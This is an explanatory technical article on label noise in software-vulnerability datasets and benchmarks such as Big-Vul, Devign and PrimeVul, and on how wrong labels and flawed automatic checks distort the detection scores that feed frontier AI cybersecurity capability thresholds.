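# Label Noise in Cybersecurity Evaluation Datasets and Its Effect on Frontier Capability Thresholds

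## Labels, automatic checks and capability thresholds

Developers of large AI models test how well their models find and exploit security flaws in software, partly to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Much of the grading is automatic. Each test item comes with either a label, which is a stored answer, or an automatic check, which is a program that tests whether a submission passes. Both can be wrong, and machine-learning researchers use the term label noise for labels that differ from the ground truth, meaning the facts the labels should record.

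A wrong label reaches a safety decision in three steps. First, someone derives the label from an imperfect source, often a program's change history. An evaluation then uses the label to score a model, which makes the score too high or too low. Finally, the developer's staff consider the score alongside other evidence to judge whether the model has become capable enough to need additional safeguards.

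### Vulnerabilities and the records of them

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Whether a behaviour is harmful depends on what the program ought to allow, and MITRE notes that this policy is generally implicit. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. A proof of concept only has to demonstrate the vulnerability by triggering it, and a file that crashes the program is usually enough.

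Here is a small vulnerable function in C:

```c
int read_name(const char *msg) {
    char name[64];
    size_t len = length_field(msg);   /* the sender picks this number */
    memcpy(name, msg + 4, len);       /* nothing compares it with 64 */
    return store(name);
}
```

The function sets aside 64 bytes for a name and then copies as many bytes as the sender asks for. A message with a length of 200 overwrites 136 bytes of neighbouring memory. Adding one line before the copy, `if (len > sizeof(name)) return -1;`, prevents this. A recorded change to a code base is called a commit, and the one that adds this line is a vulnerability-fixing commit.

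Two public catalogues describe such flaws. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, a CVE ID refers to one specific vulnerability, and its CVE Record holds the descriptive data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports over 40,000 such entries for 2024 alone. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) instead sorts weaknesses by type. `read_name` belongs to CWE-787, the class for out-of-bounds writes. A single flaw can involve more than one class. MITRE describes chains in which one weakness produces another, such as an integer overflow (CWE-190) that leads to a buffer overflow (CWE-120), so a test that asks for a single class has two defensible answers for such a flaw.

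A memory error doesn't always crash a program. The 136 stray bytes, for example, may land somewhere harmless. Testers therefore compile programs with a sanitizer, a tool that inserts checks around risky operations and stops the program with an error report when a check fails. LLVM's widely used *AddressSanitizer* detects out-of-bounds accesses, uses of memory after the program has released it, and a few related errors, but makes the program run about twice as slowly. It doesn't detect vulnerabilities that involve no memory error, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's invoices, even though these can be serious.

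Some records of a flaw prove much more than others. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reader can conclude from each record of a flaw much like the one in `read_name`. A CWE class shows that someone assigned a category. The label "vulnerable" on a function shows that someone asserted it, but not which statement is at fault or whether an attacker can reach it. A fix shows that a developer with the right to change the code did so to address the problem, although some of the changed lines may have nothing to do with security. Only a proof of concept that runs shows that the faulty behaviour is reachable, at least in the tested environment. Proofs of concept are scarce, so large datasets rely on commits. The paper cites a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept.

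### Four kinds of test item

Cybersecurity tests for AI models use four kinds of item, and something different plays the part of the label in each.

| Kind of item | Example | What plays the part of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Code to classify | Is `read_name` vulnerable? | The stored answer "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" |
| Task with a runnable submission | Write an input that triggers the flaw in `read_name`. | An automatic check that runs the input and looks for a crash |
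| Capture-the-flag challenge | Break into this practice server and read the secret in `flag.txt`. | The secret string, or flag, that the organisers planted |
| Question with an answer key | Which CWE class covers an out-of-bounds write? | The keyed answer, CWE-787 |

Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed 227 studies and found that vulnerability detection is most often framed as classification. The labels mostly come from past fixes. *VulValidate* (2026) describes BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul as widely used datasets whose function labels derive from historical vulnerability information and source changes. It also notes that finding the commit that fixed a vulnerability is a different task from finding the function responsible for it. For example, if a commit repairs `read_name` and also tidies up a harmless function next to it, a rule that labels every function changed in the commit as vulnerable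 will mislabel the harmless one.

For tasks with a runnable submission the standard example is CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, give an AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and react to the results, a description of a known flaw and the source code from before the fix. The agent has to write a proof of concept. A differential check then runs this input on two builds of the program, both with sanitizers. If V is the vulnerable version, F the fixed version and p the submitted input, the rule amounts to:

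score(p) = 1 if p crashes V and does not crash F, otherwise 0

The comparison with F is meant to tie the crash to the right flaw. An input that crashes both versions has presumably triggered something that the fix did not change, but this is uncertain because the rule compares only the two outcomes, not their causes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes capture-the-flag exercises as structured challenges in an isolated environment. Checking a flag is trivial because the submitted string either matches or it doesn't. But a match doesn't prove that the model did the hacking, and the Forum warns that some successes may come from published solutions in a model's training data. Question sets have the simplest labels, but the person who wrote the answer key may have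 been mistaken, or a question may have two right answers.

Whether a stored label is correct does not depend on what a model submits, but an automatic check can grade one submission correctly and the next incorrectly, so its error rate depends partly on the submissions. Even if an audit finds few errors on one model's submissions, the check may make more on another's.

### False passes, false fails and the usual scores

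A false pass is a submission that scores as a success although it did not do what the task was meant to measure. A false fail is a correct submission that scores as a failure, or a task that no correct submission can pass. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) explains how the differential check can produce both. Suppose the fixed version of a program repairs `read_name` and also an unrelated bug in the image parser. An input that triggers the parser bug crashes the old version but not the new one, so it passes, and the agent gets credit for reproducing the `read_name` flaw, which it never triggered. Now suppose the fix for `read_name` is incomplete and leaves a second path to the same overflow. An agent that finds this path has done what the task asked, but its input crashes both versions, so the check rejects it.

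The main result reported for such tasks is the success rate, which false passes raise and false fails lower. If a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, but 5 of those passes are false passes and 4 of the 30 failures are false fails, it really solved 69. The score is off by only one point, but the verdicts on nine individual tasks are wrong. Errors of this size matter more near saturation, when the best models all score too close to the top for a benchmark to separate them. If 4 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are unpassable, a model can score at most 96% without false passes, and a model at 95% may have only one real failure left.

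Classification uses other measures. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) sets out the usual definitions, with "vulnerable" as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the model flags, and a false positive (FP) is a safe function that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a vulnerable function that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a safe function that it leaves alone. From these counts come:

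- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a model flags 60, of which 40 are vulnerable. Precision is 40/60, or 0.67, recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are right, is much higher at 97%, but a program that calls every function safe would get 95% on the same set. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one item in a hundred is vulnerable and the same strategy reaches 99%.

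An F1 score also means little unless the reader knows how common vulnerable code is in the test set. *AEGIS* (2026) shows this with a balanced test set from PrimeVul, which has 435 vulnerable and 435 patched functions. A program that flags every function has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it raises a false alarm on every safe function. The same program would get an F1 of about 0.10 on the set of 1,000 functions above.

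False positives, which are the model's mistakes, are easy to confuse with false passes, which are mistakes in the scoring. Label noise makes them harder to tell apart because evaluators count false positives by comparing the model's answers with the labels. If a model correctly flags a vulnerable function that is labeled "not vulnerable", evaluators will count a false positive. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) therefore distinguishes between risk and disagreement rate. Risk is a classifier's error rate against the truth, and disagreement rate is its error rate against labels that may be faulty. Published detection scores are based on disagreement with the labels, unless someone has verified them.

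### Random, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

How much harm wrong labels do depends on which items get them. Consider `read_name` together with two more functions:

```c
int is_zero(int x) { return x == 0; }

void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
}
```

`is_zero` is safe. Suppose `copy_name` is vulnerable because a function in another file calls it with an unchecked length. Some reviewers would blame the caller instead, which is one reason such functions are mislabeled. The table shows the chance that each function is mislabeled under three types of noise. The percentages are invented.

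| Function | Ground truth | Random noise | Class-conditional noise | Instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_zero` | not vulnerable | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| `read_name` | vulnerable | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| `copy_name` | vulnerable | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Random noise mislabels every item at the same rate, regardless of how the code looks or whether it is vulnerable. A typist who hits the wrong key in one row out of ten, on average, would produce it. Under class-conditional noise, the rate depends only on the true class. Suppose a team marks code "not vulnerable" unless a CVE entry mentions it, and one vulnerability in five never gets an entry, regardless of how the code looks. Vulnerable functions are then mislabeled 20% of the time, while safe functions are mislabeled only through occasional slips. Under instance-dependent noise, the rate also varies between items of the same class.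 A reviewer who sees one function at a time will probably notice the missing comparison in `read_name`, but has little evidence for judging `copy_name`, whose safety depends on code in another file.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, state the difference formally. Write x for the item, y for its true class and ỹ for the stored label. Class-conditional noise satisfies

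P(ỹ | x, y) = P(ỹ | y)

so that once the true class is known, the item itself adds no information about the error. For instance-dependent noise the equation fails, and x has to stay in. With two classes, class-conditional noise comes down to two numbers, which Diochnos writes η₋ for safe items with the label "vulnerable" and η₊ for vulnerable items with the label "not vulnerable". In the table they are 0.02 and 0.20. Theorists usually require that they add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the label "vulnerable" would turn up as often on safe code as on vulnerable code, and the labels would carry no information at all.

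Of these types, random noise does the least harm to model comparisons. Diochnos explains that it preserves the expected order of competing classifiers as long as the noise rate stays below one half. Class-dependent noise may not preserve that order, because a detector that misses many vulnerabilities looks better than it is when the labels miss them too. Instance-dependent noise is even harder to handle because a few estimated rates can't describe it. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey that credits Frénay and Verleysen with a detailed analysis of these types, noted that most existing methods assumed noise independent of the item. That assumption is doubtful for vulnerability labels because they come from rules and from reviewers who see only part of the code.

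### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set out in a developer's safety policy, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its member firms' cybersecurity policies differ in wording but mostly converge on two concerns: models that substantially help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. No benchmark measures either of these directly. Developers also use simulated networks, probing by security experts, and controlled trials that compare people working with and without the model. The Forum advises them to decide on the cumulative evidence, since one evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, but says nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be enough. Benchmark scores are a regular part of that evidence. Wang and colleagues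 report that developers use CyberGym for cybersecurity evaluation in the system cards of Claude, Kimi and GLM models, the documents that describe a new model and its tests.

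## How vulnerability datasets come to carry wrong labels

Labeling code by hand is slow. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that labeling Devign, a dataset of C functions from only four projects, took around 600 hours of work by three security researchers. Most dataset builders instead use the change history as a shortcut. If a developer changed a function to fix a vulnerability, the old version was presumably vulnerable. Nong and colleagues credit this shortcut with making much larger datasets possible, and they report that the field still trains its models on them.

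### One commit, thirty labels

The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Find a vulnerability-fixing commit, through a CVE Record, a project's issue tracker or a keyword search of commit messages.
2. Take every function that the commit changed and label its old version "vulnerable".
3. Label the new versions "not vulnerable", along with all the functions in the same files that the commit left alone.

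Suppose a developer repairs `read_name`, the function that copies a name without checking its length. The file has 25 functions, and the commit changes five of them:

| Function | What the commit changes | Label of the old version | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_name` | Adds the missing length check | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| `handle_message` | Calls `read_name` and now deals with its new error value | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
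| `read_address` | Replaces the number 64 with a named constant of the same value | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| `open_log` | Puts the log file in a different folder | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| `print_help` | Indents two lines differently | vulnerable | not vulnerable |

The other 20 functions get the label "not vulnerable". Suppose one of them, `read_title`, lacks the same length check, and nobody has noticed yet.

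This commit produces 30 labeled items: five old versions, five new versions and 20 untouched functions. Although 25 of the 30 labels (83%) are right, only one of the five "vulnerable" labels is. The class-conditional error rates are 4/28, or 0.14, for η₋ (safe items labeled "vulnerable") and 1/2 for η₊ (vulnerable items labeled "not vulnerable"). Safe functions are so much more common than vulnerable ones that even a modest η₋ fills the class labeled "vulnerable" with harmless code.

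### Where each step goes wrong

Some labels are wrong because the commit they came from didn't fix a vulnerability. Keyword searches are the most prone to this error. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that commits containing the word "memory" often had nothing to do with unsafe memory operations. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found Devign commits with messages such as "instrument memory management" and "remove ad-hoc leak checking code". Human reviewers had apparently accepted these as security fixes because of the vocabulary.

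CVE Records often link to the patch, so dataset builders don't have to guess from keywords, but they can still trace a record to the wrong code. Chromium, the open-source browser project, supplies 36% of the vulnerable entries in the Big-Vul dataset. Its code is not natively hosted on GitHub, and Croft and colleagues found that Big-Vul's builders had traced most of Chromium's vulnerability reports incorrectly. Links in issue trackers can also mislead, because developers discussing a flaw may link to the commit that introduced it as well as the one that fixed it. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included", and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

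Even when the commit is the right one, the second step mislabels any function the commit changed that wasn't flawed. `open_log` and `read_address` were changed in what software researchers call a tangled commit, in which a developer does several unrelated jobs at once. The developer did have to change `handle_message` because of the fix, but that function never had a flaw. Some flaws also span more than one function. A race condition, for example, arises when two parts of a program interfere with each other's timing, and a reader who sees only one of the functions involved may find nothing wrong with it.

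Bookkeeping errors also cause wrong labels. *An investigation of Quality Issues in Vulnerability Detection Datasets* (Guo and Bettaieb, 2024) gives the example of a function from the image library LibPNG. A dataset labels the function as vulnerable and lists it under its CVE number, but the stored code already contains the patch.

The label noise is therefore instance-dependent. Croft and colleagues observed that correct labels typically come from simple, focused fixes, so a function's chance of a wrong label depends on whether the developer who last changed it kept the change simple and focused.

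The third step has the weakest evidence, because "not vulnerable" usually means only that nobody has reported a problem. Guo and Bettaieb give the example of `decode_main_header` in the video software FFmpeg. Any dataset collected before anyone reported its flaw would label it secure. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Croft and colleagues cite their own earlier study, which found at least twice as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones in its dataset, but this figure includes only flaws that someone eventually found.

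Unannounced fixes produce the same kind of error. A developer may repair a vulnerability without describing the change as a security fix, so neither a keyword search nor a CVE Record leads to it. In Devign, Croft and colleagues found fixes that existed on several parallel branches of a project. The dataset's builders had recognised the fix on one branch but treated the same change on another as ordinary work, partly because the commit messages on merged branches didn't mention security. As a result, the dataset labelled the same vulnerable code as both vulnerable and non-vulnerable.

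### Five datasets and their labeling methods

The best-known datasets apply the recipe differently, and one replaces most of it with a software tool. The last column gives the number of studies that used each dataset, out of the 227 that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed.

| Dataset | How the builders find fixes | What they label "vulnerable" | What they label "not vulnerable" | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
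| Devign (2019) | Keyword search, then a majority vote of three researchers on each likely fix | Functions changed by a security fix | Functions changed by other commits | 53 |
| Big-Vul (2020) | Patches linked from CVE entries | Old versions of all changed functions | New versions and untouched functions in the same files | 50 |
| D2A (2021) | Comparison of a tool's warnings before and after a commit | Functions with a warning that disappears | Functions with a warning that remains | 10 |
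| CVEfixes (2021) | Patches linked from CVE Records | Old versions of all changed functions | New versions and untouched functions | 14 |
| DiverseVul (2023) | Two websites that track security issues | Old versions of all changed functions | New versions and untouched functions in the same files | 21 |

Researchers still use these older datasets. Devign and Big-Vul are by far the two most popular in the review, which runs to June 2025. CVEfixes is less dated than its year suggests, because its builders can rerun an automated pipeline to add new entries. The release that Kaniewski and colleagues examined covers CVEs published up to July 2024.

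Devign is the only one of the five with systematic human review, but the reviewers voted on whole commits. Once they accepted a commit as a security fix, Devign labeled every function the commit changed as vulnerable. Both `handle_message` and `print_help` would therefore have been labeled vulnerable, as they would in Big-Vul.

D2A labels code by running Infer, a static analysis tool, on successive versions of six projects. Infer scans code for suspicious patterns without executing it. If Infer warns about a line before a commit but not after it, D2A treats the commit as a fix and the function containing that line as vulnerable. This avoids the tangled-commit problem, since the warning points to a particular place in the code. But it also makes the label depend on the tool, and over 97% of the warnings in D2A belong to the class that Infer rates as least reliable.

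DiverseVul and CVEfixes follow the standard method most closely. DiverseVul is the larger of the two in C and C++, with 18,945 functions labeled "vulnerable" and 330,492 labeled "not vulnerable" from 7,514 commits. Both teams knew of the problem. Nong and colleagues note that the CVEfixes paper warns that not every function changed in a fix is vulnerable, and Chen and colleagues audited their own DiverseVul labels.

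### The audit by Croft and colleagues

The most cited check of these labels covered four datasets, one for each common source of labels: public vulnerability databases (Big-Vul), developers' own records (Devign), tools (D2A), and synthetic code (Juliet). Juliet consists of small test programs generated from known vulnerable patterns.

Croft and colleagues drew 70 random functions labeled "vulnerable" from each dataset. Two of the researchers, each with two to five years of security experience, independently read the description of the fix, the changed lines and the rest of the function, and judged whether the changed code was related to the reported vulnerability. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.627 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 70 functions per dataset, the margin of error is about 10 percentage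 points at 90% confidence.

The table converts their published percentages back into numbers of functions.

| Dataset | Correct | Wrong | Not a vulnerability fix | Cleanup around a real fix | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 56 (80%) | 14 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Big-Vul | 38 (54.3%) | 32 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| D2A | 20 (28.6%) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Juliet | 70 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three real-world datasets, between 20% and 71% of the sampled "vulnerable" labels were wrong, so about 29% to 80% were correct.

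The errors mostly reflect how each dataset was built. All 50 of D2A's errors come from the first step, because its builders relied on an unreliable tool and an equally unreliable search for fixes. Most of Devign's are irrelevant edits or cleanup, as expected when people vet the commits but not the functions. Juliet's perfect result is the least informative of the four, because its flaws were written in deliberately, leaving no history to misread, and its programs are much simpler than real software.

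If anything, these figures overstate how accurate the labels are. The reviewers checked only whether the code was relevant to the flaw, not whether an attacker could exploit it. They counted ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls a vulnerable one, as correct. They reviewed only the "vulnerable" labels, reasoning that nobody can reliably certify code as free of vulnerabilities, so the audit provides no direct evidence about functions like `read_title`.

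### Why two audits of the same data disagree

Other researchers got much lower numbers for the same datasets. Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in DiverseVul and found 60% of the labels correct. They checked another 50 from a combined pool of three datasets that start from CVE Records, and found 51.7% correct for CVEfixes, 47.8% for CrossVul and 25% for Big-Vul. Ding and colleagues applied the same criteria to 50 functions from Devign, but had three reviewers decide by majority vote. They found 24% correct, where Croft and colleagues had found 80%.

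Small samples are part of the explanation, but chance alone can't plausibly explain the difference between 80% and 24%. The combined sample of 50 functions covered three datasets, and the published percentages only work out if Big-Vul's figure is based on 32 functions, 8 of them correctly labeled.

The criteria differ as well. Chen and colleagues call a function vulnerable only if the flaw lies in that function and a reader can recognise it there. They do not count callers of vulnerable functions or functions that hold only part of a flaw. According to their breakdown of the errors in Big-Vul, 15.6% of the sampled functions held part of a flaw spread over several functions, and 9.4% had changed only to stay consistent with the fix. Counting both groups as vulnerable would remove most of this strictness and raise the label accuracy from 25% to 50%, close to the 54.3% that Croft and colleagues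 report. Chen and colleagues also consider the two results largely consistent.

The same exercise fails for Devign. Ding and colleagues put 18% of their sample in the "spread over several functions" group and none in the "consistent with the fix" group, so the more lenient count gives only 42%. They judged the remaining 58% of functions irrelevant to security, mostly because the whole commit was. They attribute the gap mainly to their stricter criteria, which seems right only if those criteria include a stricter reading of the commits. The two teams apparently looked at similar changes to FFmpeg and QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, and disagreed about whether the code had ever contained a vulnerability.

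Devign therefore has no single label accuracy. The figure depends on how a vulnerable function is defined, so anyone quoting it has to say whose definition it assumes. For some patches, the supplied code doesn't support a reliable label under any definition.

### Duplicated code is a separate problem

Papers that criticize datasets for wrong labels often also criticize them for duplicates, which are a separate defect. A duplicate is a second copy of a function, and both copies may be labeled correctly. Duplicates do harm when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because the model can then score by remembering the answer.

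Croft and colleagues measured the two separately. They counted a function as a duplicate if the dataset contained a near-identical function with the same label. The shares were:

- 10% in Devign
- 17% in Big-Vul
- 84% in Juliet
- 98% in D2A

D2A's figure is so extreme because its builders stored a function again each time the tool flagged a different line in it, and because two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, share most of their history.

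Duplication and mislabeling can occur separately. Juliet is the clearest example, since it consists mostly of duplicates but the audit found no wrong labels in it. In Devign, Ding and colleagues judged three quarters of the "vulnerable" labels to be wrong, but found that only 0.6% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set.

People confuse duplicates with wrong labels partly because both make published scores untrustworthy. When Croft and colleagues removed duplicates shared between the training and test sets of D2A, without correcting any labels, a detector's correlation with the labels fell from 0.774 to 0.141, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same step made almost no difference on Big-Vul.

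The other reason is that the defects sometimes occur in the same function. `print_help` appears in the dataset twice, with its old version labeled "vulnerable" and its new version "not vulnerable", although the two differ only in their indentation. At least one of those labels must be wrong. DiverseVul's deduplication compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text, but it didn't strip out the spaces first, and one extra space produces a different hash. Chen and colleagues later traced 4% of the DiverseVul labels in their sample to whitespace-only edits, and 6% of the labels in their combined sample from the other three datasets.

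Identical functions with opposite labels are useful to an auditor because a program can find them without any security analysis. Croft and colleagues found such conflicts for 47% of the entries in D2A, 25% in Juliet, 0.9% in Devign and 0.1% in Big-Vul. A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are good, because a conflict shows up only if the same code appears twice. This check would miss a flaw like the one in `read_title`, which appears in the data once. Juliet's conflicts come from helper functions that appear in both vulnerable and safe programs and, like `copy_name`, are dangerous only when another function passes them certain values.

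### PrimeVul's stricter labeling rules

Ding and colleagues tried to keep the convenience of labeling by commit while avoiding most of the errors. Their dataset, PrimeVul, starts from the merged contents of Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left Devign out because so many of its commits had turned out to be unrelated to security. They then labeled a changed function "vulnerable" only if it met at least one of two rules:

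- **OneFunc:** it is the only function that the commit changed.
- **NVDCheck:** the vulnerability's description in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs, names the function. It is also enough if the description names the file and the commit changed no other function in it.

OneFunc labels nothing in the invented commit because the developer changed five functions. NVDCheck labels `read_name` as vulnerable if the description mentions it by name. If the description mentions only the file, NVDCheck also labels nothing, and the whole commit drops out of the dataset. Either way, `print_help` is not labeled as vulnerable.

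To test the rules, the team checked 50 functions labeled by each, in the same way as for Devign. OneFunc was right 86% of the time and NVDCheck 92%. The difference is three functions, too few to show that one rule is better. The gap between these rules and the older datasets is much larger. SVEN, a hand-labeled dataset, did about as well at 94%, but it has only 803 vulnerable functions, compared with 6,968 in PrimeVul.

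The people who judged PrimeVul's labels had also designed the rules, and their sample again contained only "vulnerable" functions. The 228,800 functions labeled "not vulnerable" are the repaired versions and the untouched functions from the same commits, so `read_title` would still be among them with the wrong label. The rules probably also favour simple flaws, since a vulnerability whose repair changes four functions can get in only if its description is specific enough. DiverseVul alone has almost three times as many functions labeled "vulnerable" as PrimeVul kept from all four sources.

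PrimeVul differs from earlier datasets in how it removes duplicates and splits the data, as well as in its labels. Ding and colleagues removed spaces and line breaks before checking for duplicates, which left no copies of vulnerable training functions in the test set. They also split the data by date, using the oldest 80% of the functions for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit together. A random split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set.

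### How scores changed on PrimeVul

The team trained five open models, all from 2024 or earlier, and compared their F1 scores in three settings:

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
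| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The paper's headline result is that StarCoder2's score fell from 0.68 to 0.03. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the lower score came from training the model on one dataset and testing it on another. After training on PrimeVul, the model scored 0.18, which is a fairer comparison but still a very poor result.

Accuracy stayed at about 97% and did not reveal the problem, so Ding and colleagues also measured the share of vulnerabilities a model misses when false alarms are limited to at most 0.5% of safe functions. The five models trained on PrimeVul missed between 89% and 92%. Results barely improved when vulnerable examples were given more weight in training, or when UniXcoder was trained to separate examples with different labels more sharply.

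A further test paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, with at least 80% of the text in common within each pair. A model got credit only if it classified both functions correctly. StarCoder2 did so for 2.3% of the pairs and called both functions safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task but could reason step by step, got 12.9% right, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

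The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in F1 from 0.68 to 0.18 is due to better labels, because the labels, the duplicates, the split by date and the share of vulnerable functions all changed at once. The effect of the last change is easy to estimate. About 5.8% of the functions in Big-Vul are labeled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. A detector that finds 70% of vulnerabilities and raises false alarms on 2% of safe functions would have an F1 of 0.69 at the first rate and 0.58 at the second. That accounts for roughly a fifth of the fall, and the other changes account for the rest in unknown proportions. Isolating the effect of the labels would require scoring the same model on the same functions with both the old and the corrected labels.

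## What wrong labels do to a detection score

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to see with a detector that makes no mistakes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions. 100 of them are labeled vulnerable, but only 50 of those really are. Another 10 are labeled "not vulnerable" but have flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The detector flags all 60 functions that are actually vulnerable.

| | No undiscovered flaws | 10 undiscovered flaws |
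|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labeled "vulnerable" | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged, labeled "not vulnerable" | 0 | 10 |
| Not flagged, labeled "vulnerable" | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged, labeled "not vulnerable" | 900 | 890 |
| Precision | 100% | 83% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 67% | 62.5% |

Every answer behind these scores is correct, but the 50 safe functions mislabeled as vulnerable count as misses, and the 10 newly discovered vulnerabilities count as false alarms.

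### The general formulas

For a detector that does make mistakes, let P be its true precision, R its true recall and f the share of safe functions that it flags. As before, η₊ is the chance that a vulnerable function has the label "not vulnerable", and η₋ is the chance that a safe one has the label "vulnerable". Let q be the share of "vulnerable" labels that are right. If the noise is class-conditional and the detector's answers are unrelated to the label errors within each class, its expected scores are:

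observed precision = P(1 − η₊) + (1 − P)η₋

observed recall = qR + (1 − q)f

The first formula splits the flagged functions into a share P that is really vulnerable, which count as hits unless they are mislabeled, and the rest, which are safe and count as hits only if they are mislabeled. The second formula splits the functions labeled "vulnerable" into a share q that has a real flaw and the rest, which are safe. The detector finds the real flaws at its true rate R and flags the safe functions only by mistake.

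The value of q depends on how common vulnerable code is. If π is the true share of vulnerable functions, then

q = π(1 − η₊) / [π(1 − η₊) + (1 − π)η₋]

In the right-hand column of the table, π is 0.06, η₊ is 10/60 and η₋ is 50/940, so q is 0.5 and the formulas give the 83% and 50% above.

A perfect detector's observed recall equals q, the quantity that most label audits estimate. Croft and colleagues found that 54.3% of the sampled "vulnerable" labels in Big-Vul were correct, which in effect caps a perfect detector's recall at about 54% and its F1 at 0.70. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017), which tests methods for training on noisy labels, likewise describes the noise by η₊ and 1 − q, because positives are often rare in detection tasks.

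### Why rare vulnerabilities make precision fragile

Ten undiscovered flaws among 900 functions is an error rate of 1.1%, yet it lowered the perfect detector's precision by 17 points. The drop is so large because only 50 flaws were correctly labeled, so the other ten made up a sixth of the functions the detector flagged.

This gets worse as flaws become rarer. Suppose that every "vulnerable" label is right and 1% of the "not vulnerable" labels hide a flaw. If 50% of the functions are labeled vulnerable, a perfect detector has a measured precision of 99%. That falls to 92% if 10% are labeled vulnerable, 76% if 3% are (roughly the share in PrimeVul's test set), and 50% if 1% are. In the last case, about half of the real flaws are mislabeled, even though 99% of all labels are right.

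Auditors rarely check the "not vulnerable" labels, so the error rate that matters most for precision is usually the one nobody has measured.

### How a worse detector gets a better score

The formulas assume that a detector's answers are independent of the label errors, which is false if the detector learned from labels with the same errors. When wrong labels follow a pattern in the code, such as a project's coding style or the kind of function developers tend to tidy up during a fix, the detector can learn the pattern and reproduce the errors on the test set.

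The table compares the perfect detector with an invented one trained on faulty labels, using the test set with 10 undiscovered flaws.

| Functions flagged | Perfect detector | Detector trained on faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Of 50 real flaws labeled "vulnerable" | 50 | 35 |
| Of 50 safe functions labeled "vulnerable" | 0 | 40 |
| Of 10 undiscovered flaws | 10 | 0 |
| Of 890 other safe functions | 0 | 5 |
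| **F1 against the labels** | 62.5% | 83% |
| **F1 against the truth** | 100% | 50% |

Something similar happens on Big-Vul. PrimeVul did not score the same trained model with both the old and the corrected labels, but *VulValidate* comes close to doing so. AI agents corrected the labels by running the code and trying to trigger each supposed flaw. The two test sets differ slightly because functions the agents could not decide on were dropped. The table shows the results for five detectors trained on Big-Vul's original labels. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random function labeled "vulnerable" higher than a random one labeled "not vulnerable", so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

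| Detector | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | AUC, original labels | AUC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.841 | 0.899 |
| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.729 | 0.714 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.695 | 0.705 |

With corrected labels, CodeT5's recall stayed at 83%, but its precision fell from 94% to 48%, so about half of the functions it flagged as vulnerable were labeled safe.

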